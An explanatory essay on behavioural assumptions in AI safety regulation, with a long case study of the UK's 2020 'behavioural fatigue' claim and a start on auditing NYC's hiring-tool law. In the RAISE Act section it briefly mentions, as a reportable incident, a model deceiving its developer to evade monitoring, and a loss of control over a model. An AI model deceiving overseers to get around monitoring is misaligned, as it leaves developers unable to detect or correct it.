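# Untested behavioural assumptions in AI safety policy and how to check them

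## What a behavioural assumption is and why rules depend on it

A behavioural assumption is a prediction, stated or implied, of what people or organisations will do in response to a rule. A speed limit rests on the prediction that most drivers will slow down. A law that requires AI companies to report accidents rests on the prediction that they will notice accidents and report them. Such predictions can be wrong even when the rule has a good aim and is carefully drafted.

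Schneider and Ingram (1990), in *Behavioral Assumptions of Policy Tools*, started from the premise that public policy almost always tries to get people to do things they would not otherwise do, or enables them to do so. For a policy to work, they wrote, many people in different situations have to act in line with it. Those people include officials. Gofen, Moseley and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioural governance in the policy process*, count decision-makers and the staff who carry out a policy alongside its targets, so a rule depends on predictions about how regulators will behave as well as the people they regulate.

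Lawmakers seldom write these predictions down. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* comes close in its opening findings, which include the statement that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The act's deadlines and fines are meant to make developers take that care.

### The main AI laws and where they stand

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, it bans nine practices and treats uses such as CV-sorting software and credit scoring as high-risk, with separate rules for general-purpose models. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*) delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for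 AI inside regulated products.

Three American states regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The first law, California's SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they will assess and limit severe risks, and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days (Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*). One such incident would be a loss of control over a model that injures someone. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for an incident report. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but registration is already open, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports the announcement of an enforcement team in November. Illinois's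 SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, adds a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the framework and audit duties start a year later.

Two other laws cover particular products. California's SB 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship with the user. One of its rules requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours of continuing use, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past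 year.

### False, untested, or tested somewhere else

Saying that nobody has shown that companies will obey a rule is different from saying that they will not obey it. The two claims are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies.

The AI Act's high-risk rules were meant to rely on technical standards, and the assumption that these would be ready on time has already proved false. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline, and then missed the Commission's extension to August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. The amendment gives the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The assumption was therefore also critical, meaning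 that its failure changes the decision to adopt a rule or the rule's design. Once an assumption has failed like this, policymakers have to change the rule, and more research into whether the assumption holds won't help.

An untested assumption is one that people rely on without evidence from the people, behaviour and setting it concerns. It may still be true. No developer has yet had to file an incident report under the RAISE Act, so the prediction that developers will file within 72 hours is untested. The claim that the British public would soon tire of Covid-19 restrictions was also untested when it entered the debate in March 2020. An untested assumption is worth testing if the harm from being wrong would outweigh the expense and effort of a test.

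Some evidence comes from a different setting. California's year with SB 53 is the obvious source of evidence about New York, since the large developers are mostly the same firms. But California's reporting deadline is 15 days, and New York's is 72 hours. A company that reliably reports within 15 days, after its lawyers have settled what happened, has not shown that it will report within 72 hours, while they are still arguing. The evidence may also concern a different behaviour. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when most such measures were voluntary. That is decent evidence that leading developers will publish a framework, but little evidence of whether they will follow one when doing so delays a product.

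Whether evidence from one setting applies in another is a matter of judgement, and experience in other policy areas is a reason for caution. ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, uses examples including vaccination policy to argue that the same mix of measures can produce different outcomes in different contexts. The judgement depends on whether any known difference between the settings could plausibly reverse the result. For example, a deadline one-fifth as long might reverse it, but a different state seal on the form could not.

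### The steps between a rule and its effect

Take the RAISE Act's incident reports as the example. For the duty to make anyone safer, several things have to happen in turn.

The rule has to cover the source of the risk. The Act applies to developers whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It does not cover a dangerous incident with a smaller model.

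The developer then has to know both that the rule exists and that a reportable event has happened. OpenAI's lawyers have certainly heard of the RAISE Act, but a small employer that uses a hiring tool may never have heard of Local Law 144. One kind of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The developer can report such an incident only if it discovers the deception.

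The next step is compliance, which means doing what the rule requires. Schneider and Ingram list five reasons why people do not take the actions a policy needs: they think the law does not direct or authorise them to act, they lack the incentive, they lack the capacity, they disagree with the values behind the policy, or the situation is so uncertain that nobody knows what to do. Each reason has its own remedy, and a fine addresses only the lack of incentive. Guha and Mukherjee (2025), in *Calibrations and compliance*, find that most research on adjusting policy instruments to win compliance also concerns incentives and deterrents. The RAISE Act shows why it is useful to check which remedy a rule contains. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the clause on civil penalties names only large frontier developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue. For smaller developers,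 the duty relies on what Schneider and Ingram call an authority tool, which assumes that people will obey because the law requires it. They add that governments almost always back up such tools with something else when the target is the public rather than other officials.

Compliance also has to lower the risk, and a report can't do that by itself. The codified section, the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), requires a state office to review developers' reports and allows it to pass them to other agencies. Any safety gained from the reporting duty depends on what those officials do with the reports.

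Finally, people look for ways around a burden. The drafters foresaw some of these. A company cannot escape the $500 million line by splitting itself up, because its affiliates' revenue counts too, and the computing total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. But the 72 hours start only when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe it has, so a developer could avoid the deadline by investigating less. If the rule led even a few companies to do that, it would make them more dangerous than they were before.

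### The formula, and when multiplying goes wrong

The steps fit into a simple formula:

*effect = (share covered × share complying × reduction in risk per complier) − risk moved elsewhere*

The shares should be measured by risk rather than by headcount. If one company in ten creates most of the danger, a law that covers only the other nine covers little of the risk. "Share complying" means the share of the risk covered by the rule, not of all risk. It also reflects whether people know about their duty, since those who don't can comply only by luck.

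Suppose a law covers developers who account for 80% of the risk, 80% of that risk comes from developers who comply, and complying halves a developer's risk. Total risk then falls by 32% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32). If some customers dislike the new restrictions and move to a model the law doesn't cover, adding back 5% of the original risk, the net reduction is 27%.

A rule that depends on a long chain of steps fails more often than people expect. If knowing about a rule is counted separately from complying with it, there are four steps. The rule has to cover the people involved, they have to know about it, they have to comply, and their compliance has to have the intended effect. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the overall success rate falls from 80% after the first step to 64%, 51% and finally 41%. A committee could judge each of the four assumptions reasonable and still approve a rule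 that works in only 41% of cases. For the rule to work in 80% of cases, each step would have to succeed about 95% of the time.

The result depends on what the 80% means. If it is the share of cases that pass each step, the rule delivers about two-fifths of its intended benefit. If it is the probability that each all-or-nothing assumption is true, the rule has a 41% chance of working and a 59% chance of not working at all. A government might accept the first and refuse the second.

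Multiplying the figures is safe when each describes only those who passed the step before: 80% of the developers covered know about the rule, and 80% of those who know about it comply. When the figures come from separate studies of all developers, multiplying them can give a badly wrong answer, because the steps may depend on each other. If the same careless fifth of developers fails at every step, 80% get through all four, but if a different fifth fails each time, only 20% do. The figure for each step is 80% in both cases. Multiplying the four gives 41%, which is the share that gets through when the steps are independent.

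The dependence that matters most for safety rules is probably between whether a developer complies and how much complying would reduce its risk. Suppose ten developers pose equal risks. Five are careful and comply with the law, but they already did most of what it requires, so complying cuts their risk by only 10%. The other five are careless and ignore the law, though complying would cut their risk by 70%. Multiplying the 50% compliance rate by the average possible reduction of 40% suggests that the law cuts total risk by 20%. The actual cut is 5%, because only the developers with little left to fix comply. The formula gives the right answer if "reduction in risk per complier" is measured among actual compliers, but it overestimates the effect fourfold if the figure comes from a study of all ten developers.

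Improving one step can also weaken another. ANZSOG warns that highly intrusive measures may produce a boomerang effect, making people who were merely hesitant more resistant. A drafter who tightens a rule so that each complier reduces risk more may end up with fewer compliers, so it makes no sense to assume that one number will stay fixed while the other improves.

### What each kind of evidence can show

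One example of a behavioural assumption is that teenagers who see one of SB 243's reminders will take a break from the chatbot.

The easiest way to check a behavioural assumption is to ask people what they would do. Their answers show what they think they would do, or what they would like a researcher to believe. Asking also helps establish whether people understand a rule and what they object to, but stated intentions are a poor guide to what people actually do. Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, point to the "privacy paradox": people say they worry a great deal about their personal data, then give it away for convenience.

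Records of behaviour, such as usage logs, show what people did but not why they did it. If sessions got shorter after the reminders began, the cause may have been the reminders or the start of the school term.

A randomised trial deals with that problem. A company shows the reminder to some users, chosen by chance, and not to others. Because only chance separates the two groups, a clear difference in their behaviour in a large trial is very likely caused by the reminder. This is why Britain's Behavioural Insights Team, a unit set up in 2010 to apply behavioural science to policy, made a practice of running trials before rolling a measure out. But a trial measures only the average effect on the people in it, for as long as it runs. Pi and colleagues argue that surveys, interviews and trials often fall short with AI systems that remember their users and build a relationship over months. Their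 argument rests on expert opinion from a workshop with 13 specialists, but the worry is reasonable, since users may stop noticing a reminder by the tenth week even if it worked in the first.

A pilot runs the rule on a small scale to see whether it can operate. It shows whether the software can identify minors, whether the reminder appears when it should, and what the rule costs. Without a comparison group, a pilot cannot show that the reminder caused any change in behaviour. The better pilots include a randomised trial.

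A natural experiment compares people or places that a rule reached at different times, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The AI Act may have created one. Some providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to meet a transparency duty for AI-generated content, while providers of newer systems had to meet it from the start. A researcher could compare systems launched just before 2 August with those launched just after. The comparison would fail if companies had hurried their launches to gain the extra months, because the two groups would then differ in more than timing.

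The American state laws offer little opportunity to test how frontier developers respond to regulation, even though they cover three states and start on different dates. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three laws to act as a national standard in practice, because the same companies offer the same models everywhere. A developer that changes its safety practices for California changes them for Texas too, which leaves no unaffected group to compare it with.

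## The claim that people would tire of restrictions, and UK policy in March 2020

Italy went into national lockdown on 9 March 2020, and most of western Europe soon followed. The United Kingdom waited until 23 March. One reason its advisers gave for waiting was the assumption that people keep to restrictions for only a limited time, so a government that starts early wastes their cooperation. This idea became known as behavioural fatigue.

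### From 9 to 23 March

At the beginning of March the government was trying to slow the virus down, which epidemiologists call mitigation. Suppression, a more ambitious approach, means cutting the average number of people each case infects to below one, so that the outbreak shrinks. According to Harvey (2020), in *Behavioral Fatigue*, the government had two arguments for mitigation. The first was that if about 60% of the population caught the virus, the resulting immunity would reduce transmission. The second was that the public would not put up with suppression for long.

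At a press conference on 9 March, Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, said there was a risk that "if we go too early, people will understandably get fatigued". On 12 March Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, said that if the government told people to stay at home too early, they would get fed up just when it most needed them to stay there. A press report that Harvey quotes described a fear in government that people would comply for "a few weeks" and then get bored. The public case for waiting included no estimate much more precise than this of how long people would comply.

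Most scientific advice on Covid-19 reached ministers through SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which Vallance and Whitty chaired. Its minutes for 13 March record some evidence that people find quarantine harder to comply with the longer it lasts, with the comment "The evidence is not strong but the effect is intuitive." SAGE had no comparable evidence about social distancing, so it relied on the general experience that a demanding behaviour is harder to keep up for a long time than a short one. Quarantine also differs from lockdown. It usually means that a few people shut themselves away after possible exposure while their neighbours carry on as normal. In a lockdown the neighbours are at home too, which may make it easier to bear.

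The case for mitigation was also failing for other reasons that day. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says it was clear by 13 March that there were several times more cases than earlier estimated, and that merely slowing the spread could leave hospitals with more patients than they could treat.

By 16 March, 681 British behavioural scientists had signed an open letter to the government. They wrote that they were "not convinced that enough is known" about behavioural fatigue, or about whether it applied in such exceptional circumstances, to base a high-risk strategy on it. They also predicted that people would be more likely to change their behaviour if the situation seemed urgent, so carrying on as normal for as long as possible would weaken the response when the government finally asked for one. They wanted the government to share its evidence if fatigue was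 a key factor in the delay, and to reconsider if it had none. Harvey, one of the signatories, reports that the government provided no evidence.

The government changed course that day, though the letter was probably not the cause. New modelling suggested that the route to herd immunity would lead to about 250,000 deaths and far more critical care patients than the health service could manage. Ministers advised people to keep their distance from others, isolate if they had symptoms, and quarantine as a household if one member fell ill. A week later, on 23 March, the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, ordered everyone to stay at home except for basic shopping, one form of exercise a day, medical or caring needs, and work they could not do from home.

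### Where the claim came from

By November 2020, when Harvey's review appeared, no person or group had accepted responsibility for the idea.

The Behavioural Insights Team was suspected early on of being the source of the idea that people would tire of restrictions. David Halpern, who led it, gave an interview in March 2020 that Harvey reads as strongly implying that he was the source, and one commentator left the briefing sure that Halpern favoured delaying a lockdown because of the risk of fatigue. The team later denied this, saying that the concept had come neither from its own work nor from SPI-B, the group of outside psychologists and social scientists who advised SAGE on behaviour. Halpern's witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) dates his formal involvement to 14 February 2020, when the top civil servant at the health department phoned to ask for his help. He could therefore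 have spread the idea before 9 March, but that doesn't show that he did.

Members of SPI-B have also said that the claim did not come from them. In July 2020, *Government delayed lockdown over fears of ‘behavioural fatigue’* (Wood, 2020) reported the view of one member, Robert West, that no such concept exists in behavioural science. SAGE also had access to people who could have said so in March. James Rubin told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he had been the behavioural scientist on the government's advisory group on respiratory viruses before the pandemic, and that SAGE invited him to its first meeting about Covid-19, which took place on 22 January.

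The remaining candidate is Whitty. An unnamed senior official told journalists that he was the main advocate of the idea, and that he had drawn partly on his experience as a doctor of patients who do not finish their course of medicine. A Downing Street spokesperson, replying on his behalf, said that he had been concerned about the timing of measures and their effect on people's wellbeing, and that SAGE had agreed on the need to balance the impact of the measures against how long the public could sustain them. This reply confirms that Whitty held the concern, but not that he was the first to raise it. As Harvey points out, an anonymous official speaking in the spring of 2020 also had obvious reasons to pass the blame to someone else.

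These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Whitty may have believed something like this from his medical work, Halpern may have believed it independently, and both could have found it too obvious to need a source. The SAGE minutes of 13 March fit that reading. The discussion they record took place after both press conferences, so it can't have been the source of what Whitty said on the 9th, and "intuitive" is the word one would expect from a committee recording what most people in the room already thought.

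The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the official public inquiry chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, reported on these decisions in November 2025. Its main account of behavioural fatigue is in chapter 4 of the first volume. In the second volume of *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, Hallett (2025) uses the advice on fatigue as her example of a lack of accountability, and blames how the government had organised its behavioural advice. When officials set up SPI-B in February 2020, they excluded communications from its remit because they saw that as a job for government. Hallett thinks they confused the wording of a message with the science of how people respond to it. The Cabinet Office and Downing Street also had their own behavioural teams. As a result, she found, advice was sometimes fragmented, the government made too little use of SPI-B, and the teams were at odds with each other.

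According to her report, Graham Medley, who co-chaired the group that modelled the epidemic, described its links with SPI-B as "non-existent initially". This mattered because both groups were needed to work out how quickly compliance would have to fall before an early lockdown became a mistake. SPI-B would have to estimate the fall, and the modellers would have to calculate its effect on infections. A review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic had already raised the problem that the government was not using SPI-B's predecessor effectively.

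Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), who are critics of lockdowns, also complain in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* that the Inquiry does not explore why governments uncritically accepted assumptions such as behavioural fatigue, or why scientific advisers failed to challenge them. They disagree with Hallett about a great deal, but both sides treat the fatigue claim as one that should have been challenged more.

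### How much difference the claim made

Harvey thinks concern about fatigue appears to have been a primary reason for choosing mitigation. That is probably too strong. The Inquiry's summary stresses that limited testing and poor surveillance hid the spread of the virus from decision-makers, and that the health department gave misleading assurances about how well prepared the country was. According to the BBC, the report says containment had failed by 12 March, but scientists did not advise a change because they were unaware how widely the virus was spreading. It also says Whitty did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment. A government that believed it still had several weeks to act would have been in no hurry, whether or not it expected people to tire of restrictions.

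The order of events supports the same conclusion. SAGE wrote on 13 March that the fatigue effect was intuitive, but the government brought in restrictions three days later. By then the estimates of how many people were infected and how many would die had changed, though nobody had refuted the fatigue claim.

Harvey also raises the possibility that fatigue was never a real reason for the delay. Some critics attribute the delay to Johnson's libertarian views, and argue that the government gave a behavioural justification because the public would find it easier to accept. As Harvey says, searching the scientific literature can't settle this. But SAGE's private minutes contain the same reasoning as the press conferences, which is some evidence that the advisers, at least, believed it.

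The fatigue claim also depended on the mitigation strategy in a way that the debate at the time mostly missed. Suppose the claim was completely true, and people would obey a lockdown for exactly three weeks and then stop. Suppose also that an outbreak has 1,000 new infections a day, and that this number quadruples every week without restrictions and halves every week with them. If the government locks down at once, daily infections fall to 500, 250 and 125 over three weeks, then rise back to 500 when people stop obeying. If it waits a week, they rise to 4,000, then fall to 2,000, 1,000 and 500. After four weeks, daily infections are the same in both cases and people will no longer obey a lockdown, but waiting has led to eight times as many daily infections at the end of each of the first three weeks.

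The two governments end up with the same level of infection because each has had one week of growth and three weeks of decline, in a different order. So a limit on how long people will cooperate is not by itself a reason to delay. It becomes one when so many people have caught the virus that immunity slows the outbreak, because a short lockdown may then do the most good shortly before the peak. Mitigation meant accepting an epidemic of that size. But if the aim was to stop the outbreak while most people were still uninfected, even a correct prediction that people would tire of restrictions gave no reason to wait.

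All this makes it hard to estimate how much harm the claim did. In *Module 2 Report*, her statement on publication, Hallett cites the best-known figure, from modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. That figure estimates the effect of the whole delay, whatever its causes, and counts only deaths up to 1 July 2020. Harvey's review gives a corresponding figure of 20,000, from the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson. The Inquiry's figure matches a model in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021), which put first-wave deaths at 48,600 and estimated that an earlier lockdown would have reduced them to 25,600. The 95% range for the lower figure was 15,900 to 38,400, so an earlier lockdown could have saved anywhere from about 10,000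 to about 33,000 lives.

Some people reject the estimate altogether. An UnHerd article (2025) accuses the Inquiry of refusing to consider peer-reviewed research on how lockdowns affected mortality. The statistician Simon Wood (2021) worked backwards from daily deaths in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* and concluded that infections were probably already falling before 23 March. Knock and colleagues, by contrast, found that only the national lockdown brought the average number of people infected by each case consistently below one. If Wood is right, ordering people to stay at home a week earlier would have saved fewer lives than the Inquiry believes, because people were already doing much of what was necessary. His result would not support the prediction of fatigue, since it suggests that the public was more willing to act than the government had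 assumed. It also doesn't show that delay was harmless. The Inquiry concluded that if the advisory measures of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or not necessary at all.

The claim that people would tire of restrictions most likely made it easier for the UK government to delay them for a few days, when it already had other reasons to wait.

### What the existing research showed

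Harvey's review, from later in 2020, is the fullest attempt to find out whether the claim had any scientific basis. He argues that if fatigue means more than "compliance goes down", it should work like tiredness in a muscle. People should become less able to keep up a behaviour the longer they do it without a break, feel exhausted, and recover after a rest. He does not count people as fatigued if they stop complying because they miss their friends, resent the rules, or think the danger has passed.

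He found little direct evidence from earlier outbreaks, and what he found was mixed. During the swine flu pandemic of 2009, researchers in Hong Kong ran 13 surveys between April and November, each with between 504 and 1,404 respondents. Use of hygiene measures such as face masks stayed fairly stable, but social distancing declined. Fatigue could explain that decline, but people's worry about catching the virus also fell over the same months, which could explain it equally well.

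Two Canadian studies of the 2003 SARS outbreak offer some evidence against the claim that people tire of restrictions. In interviews with 21 people who had spent ten days in quarantine, some said they had stayed in after their release date, or had kept avoiding crowds and washing their hands carefully. A study of 333 nurses found that those who had spent longer in quarantine in 2003 did more to avoid contact with patients, and missed more work, in 2004. They may have formed a habit of caution, or they may have come to dislike their jobs, in which case, as Harvey admits, the study has no bearing on the question.

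Harvey also looked at research that officials might have borrowed from other fields. Patients often fail to take their medicine, but the known reasons include forgetting, poor communication with doctors, and not realising that they need it when they feel well. He found no evidence that they stop because taking it has worn them out. A well-known theory in psychology held that self-control is depleted by use, but large studies failed to repeat the original results. The closest parallel is with evacuations. After several false alarms, people in the path of hurricanes or wildfires become less willing to leave, and some die as a result. They may be tired, or they may have concluded that the warnings are unreliable. Harvey thinks the parallel fails in either case, because leaving home doesn't stop a hurricane, whereas staying at home reduces infections, and people who understand this have a reason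 to continue.

He concludes that the evidence was too weak to constrain policy, which seems right. But he also says that behavioural fatigue "is not a real phenomenon", which does not follow, because a handful of ambiguous studies can't show whether something exists. His narrow definition also makes the idea easier to reject than it should be. A minister deciding when to start a lockdown needs to know whether people will still be at home in week six. Going out leads to the same infections whether people do it from exhaustion or because they miss their friends. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy. Letting people who live alone visit one other household may help with loneliness, but it would do nothing for someone who no longer believes in the danger.

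Sibony (2020), in *The UK COVID-19 Response*, written within days of the lockdown, makes what may be the better criticism. She accepts that fatigue might exist but asks why it should be chosen over other effects. People tend to think they are less likely than others to fall ill, which would reduce compliance from the first day. Some people do the opposite of what they are told when they feel their freedom is at stake. Fear of the disease increases compliance, and so does a legal order, because people no longer have to decide for themselves whether to see friends. Nobody knew how large any of these effects would be. In a Belgian survey she cites from the early weeks of social distancing, 25% of people, and 44% of those aged 18 to 21, were not observing the measures. Fatigue can hardly explain the behaviour of people who never started complying.

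### What people did

Research done after March 2020 shows how accurate the advisers' guess was, though they can't be blamed for not knowing its results.

Khanal, Schmidtke and colleagues (2024), in *Considering the Role of Behavioural Fatigue in the COVID-19 Lockdown Debates*, analysed daily surveys from April 2020, starting about a week into the lockdown. The polling company YouGov had asked people in Great Britain how much they had cut down on seeing friends, seeing family, going to work and using public transport. On a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 meant the greatest change, the average began just under 4 and fell by 0.001 a day, or 0.03 points over the month, which is 1% of the scale's range. At that rate, starting the lockdown a week earlier would have lowered compliance on any given date by 0.007 points.

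The study covers only a month and relies on people's own reports of whether they obeyed the rules. Different people answered each day, so it can't show whether particular individuals gave up. The researchers also dropped 64% of the 49,321 respondents, mostly because they had answered "not applicable" to at least one question, for example because they never used public transport. The remaining 17,962 people are not a cross-section of the country, although they had more to give up than those who were left out. Even if the true decline was ten times as fast as the study found, it would have been far from the collapse after a few weeks that the government reportedly feared.

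In the same surveys, worry about the virus fell by 0.007 a day on a five-point scale, or about 5% of the scale's length over the month, while behaviour hardly changed. Worry is not the same as weariness, but the gap shows that predicting behaviour from a change in mood can be misleading. Khanal and colleagues also tested which answers helped to forecast others a day later. How well informed people felt about social distancing helped to forecast their behaviour, but how worried they were did not. This kind of forecasting can't prove a cause, but if the link is causal, it is good news for a government, which can explain its rules better but can't do much about people's stamina.

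Reicher and Drury (2021) centre their argument in *Pandemic fatigue?* on the difference between how people feel about restrictions and whether they follow them. They cite evidence that more than 90% of people in Britain kept to the rules of the first lockdown, including many who were suffering financially or psychologically. People can be sick of a restriction and still obey it because they think it is right or because everyone else is obeying it. A survey in which most people say they are tired of lockdown is therefore not evidence that they are about to break it.

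Evidence from longer periods and more countries gives Whitty more support. *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) used survey answers from 238,797 people in 14 countries between March and December 2020, together with mobility and policy data from 124 countries. Physical distancing declined enough to matter, but the decline slowed over time, with small recoveries later in the year, and was weaker in countries where people trust each other more. Mask-wearing, which is much less of a burden, rose steadily.

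Studies of movement and infections have also found that restrictions become less effective over time. *Lockdown Fatigue* (Goldstein, Levy Yeyati and Sartorio, 2021) compared 152 countries and found that strict lockdowns reduced deaths but had a considerably weaker effect after about four months. *Evidence of pandemic fatigue associated with stricter tiered COVID-19 restrictions* (Delussu, Tizzoni and Gauvin, 2022) tracked people's movements in Italy in the winter and spring of 2020–21, when regions moved between tiers of different severity. It found that adherence fell about twice as fast in the strictest tier as in the mildest.

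These results show that compliance with demanding restrictions tends to decline over months, and perhaps faster when the restrictions are harsher. They do not show why, because falling fear, financial pressure and a better understanding of which activities are risky would all produce the same pattern. The studies did not find that people have a fixed amount of cooperation that runs out. The case for waiting depended on that claim, and if it were true, distancing should not have recovered late in the year.

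Several British behavioural scientists think the government had cause and effect backwards. Independent SAGE's briefing *The Behavioural Science of Covid-19* (2023) presented behavioural fatigue as part of a broader outlook in which the public is the problem and officials must threaten it into compliance. Pagel, in *How the government failed on behavioural science during the pandemic*, reports the speakers' argument that this attitude bred mistrust, which then lowered compliance. Scientists set up Independent SAGE as a rival source of advice, so it was hardly neutral about the official advice. But the Inquiry gives the argument some support. According to its summary, the "Stay At Home" campaign was effective at maximising compliance in the first lockdown, and allegations of rule-breaking by ministers and advisers later undermined public confidence in their governments.

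### Two other predictions: masks and self-isolation

Early in the pandemic, some officials and scientists were reluctant to recommend face masks because they thought masks would make people careless about other precautions, an effect researchers call risk compensation. Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau looked for this effect in six experiments on masks that had also measured handwashing and together included more than 2,000 households (*Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*, 2020). The people with masks did not wash their hands less in any of the experiments, and in two they reported washing them more. None of the experiments was designed to test for risk compensation, and handwashing is only one precaution.

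Some evidence supports the worry that masks lead people to take more risks, at least when masks are mandatory. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used location data from mobile devices in the United States and found that people spent between 11 and 24 fewer minutes a day at home after their state ordered them to wear masks. In particular, they made more trips to restaurants, where diners take their masks off. But withholding masks was justified only if the extra risks outweighed the protection that masks gave, and the officials who raised the worry seldom tried to show this.

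The government made the opposite mistake with self-isolation and expected too much. From March 2020 it told people with symptoms to stay at home, and its later system of testing and contact tracing was of little use unless they did. *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK* (Smith, Potts and colleagues, 2021) drew on 37 national surveys between March 2020 and January 2021. Only 42.5% of people who had recently had symptoms said that they had isolated fully. Those who did not were more likely to be short of money, to have a dependent child at home, or to work in a key sector, which suggests that many of them were unable to comply rather than tired of complying. Reported adherence was much higher among people who had tested positive, because a positive test is harder to explain away than a cough. When the Office for National Statistics surveyed this group in England in February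 2021, about 86% said that they had followed the isolation rules in full. The official review of the test, trace and isolate system is the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report*, published in November 2026.

Taken with the lockdown surveys, these figures suggest that the government misjudged who would comply. Nearly everyone stayed at home, despite the government's doubts that the general public would, but fewer than half of people with symptoms managed to isolate, which the government had relied on them to do.

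### The checks that were missing

There was no time to run a long trial in the second week of March 2020, but five checks would have taken hours or days. The public record of the fatigue claim contains no evidence that anyone did any of them.

Nobody defined the claim. Whitty spoke of people getting fatigued, Vallance spoke of them getting fed up, and SAGE spoke of quarantine becoming harder to comply with. People can be fatigued, fed up and finding it hard to comply, but still stay at home. A usable definition would have specified a behaviour to measure, such as the share of adults who leave home in a given week for a reason the rules do not allow.

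The prediction also had no number attached, apart from "a few weeks" in a press report. The advisers needed an estimate of how far compliance would fall and by when. The modellers could then have worked out how far it had to fall before waiting became the better choice. The five-minute calculation with the two imaginary governments would have shown that, as long as the aim was suppression, the prediction could be correct and still give no reason to wait.

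The claim had no named owner. Halpern's team and SPI-B's members each said that it came from someone else, and a spokesperson answered for Whitty without saying where it had come from. An assumption register has a space for the owner's name so that when people ask for the evidence, as 681 scientists did, someone is responsible for producing it or withdrawing the claim.

Expert review would have been easy to arrange. SPI-B had existed since February, and SAGE could have asked it whether there was good evidence that people who start staying at home a week earlier will stop a week earlier. The answer could have come quickly, since hundreds of behavioural scientists signed the open letter objecting to the argument within a week of Whitty's press conference.

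Finally, nobody said what result would prove the claim wrong. Harvey suggests one that follows from the idea of fatigue. Tired people recover after a rest, so if a government lifts its restrictions for a while and then brings them back, compliance should return stronger than before. If people comply less well the second time than they would have with no break, fatigue is the wrong explanation. A quicker test was available in March. Italy had been in lockdown since the 9th, and British officials could have agreed in advance to stop using the argument if Italians were still staying at home after three weeks. They could have brought in their own restrictions in the meantime, so the test need not have delayed them. With no such result agreed, the claim outlasted the policy it had helped to defend. Harvey found ministers and advisers still worrying about fatigue after 16 March, and he thinks the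 same worry lay behind a proposal to switch restrictions on and off as intensive care units filled and emptied.

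## How to find and rank the assumptions in an AI rule

The prediction that the British public would tire of restrictions was hard to check partly because nobody had worded it in a way that could turn out false. A drafter can avoid this problem in a few days by listing the predictions a rule depends on, wording each so that evidence could refute it, putting someone's name beside it, grading the evidence, and deciding which to check first. New York City's Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools, is a good worked example because several groups have measured what happened after it came into force in July 2023.

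### Reading the duties

The first step is to mark every duty in the text. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces Local Law 144, lists three on its official page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*: an employer that uses a covered tool must make sure the yearly bias audit is done, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

For each duty, such as posting the audit results, the drafter asks who has to do what, what they need to know, what it will cost them, and how likely anyone is to catch them if they don't comply.

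The Council's final bill put the burden of auditing on the employers who use the tools. According to CDIA, a trade association for data companies, the bill as introduced would have put it on vendors by banning the sale of unaudited tools. Employers far outnumber vendors and rarely have access to a tool's inner workings.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that New York City's law covers a hiring tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgement. Wright and colleagues point out in *Null Compliance* (2024) that two employers can use identical software and only one of them fall under the law. To find out whether the law covers its tool, an employer has to know how much its recruiters rely on the tool's scores.

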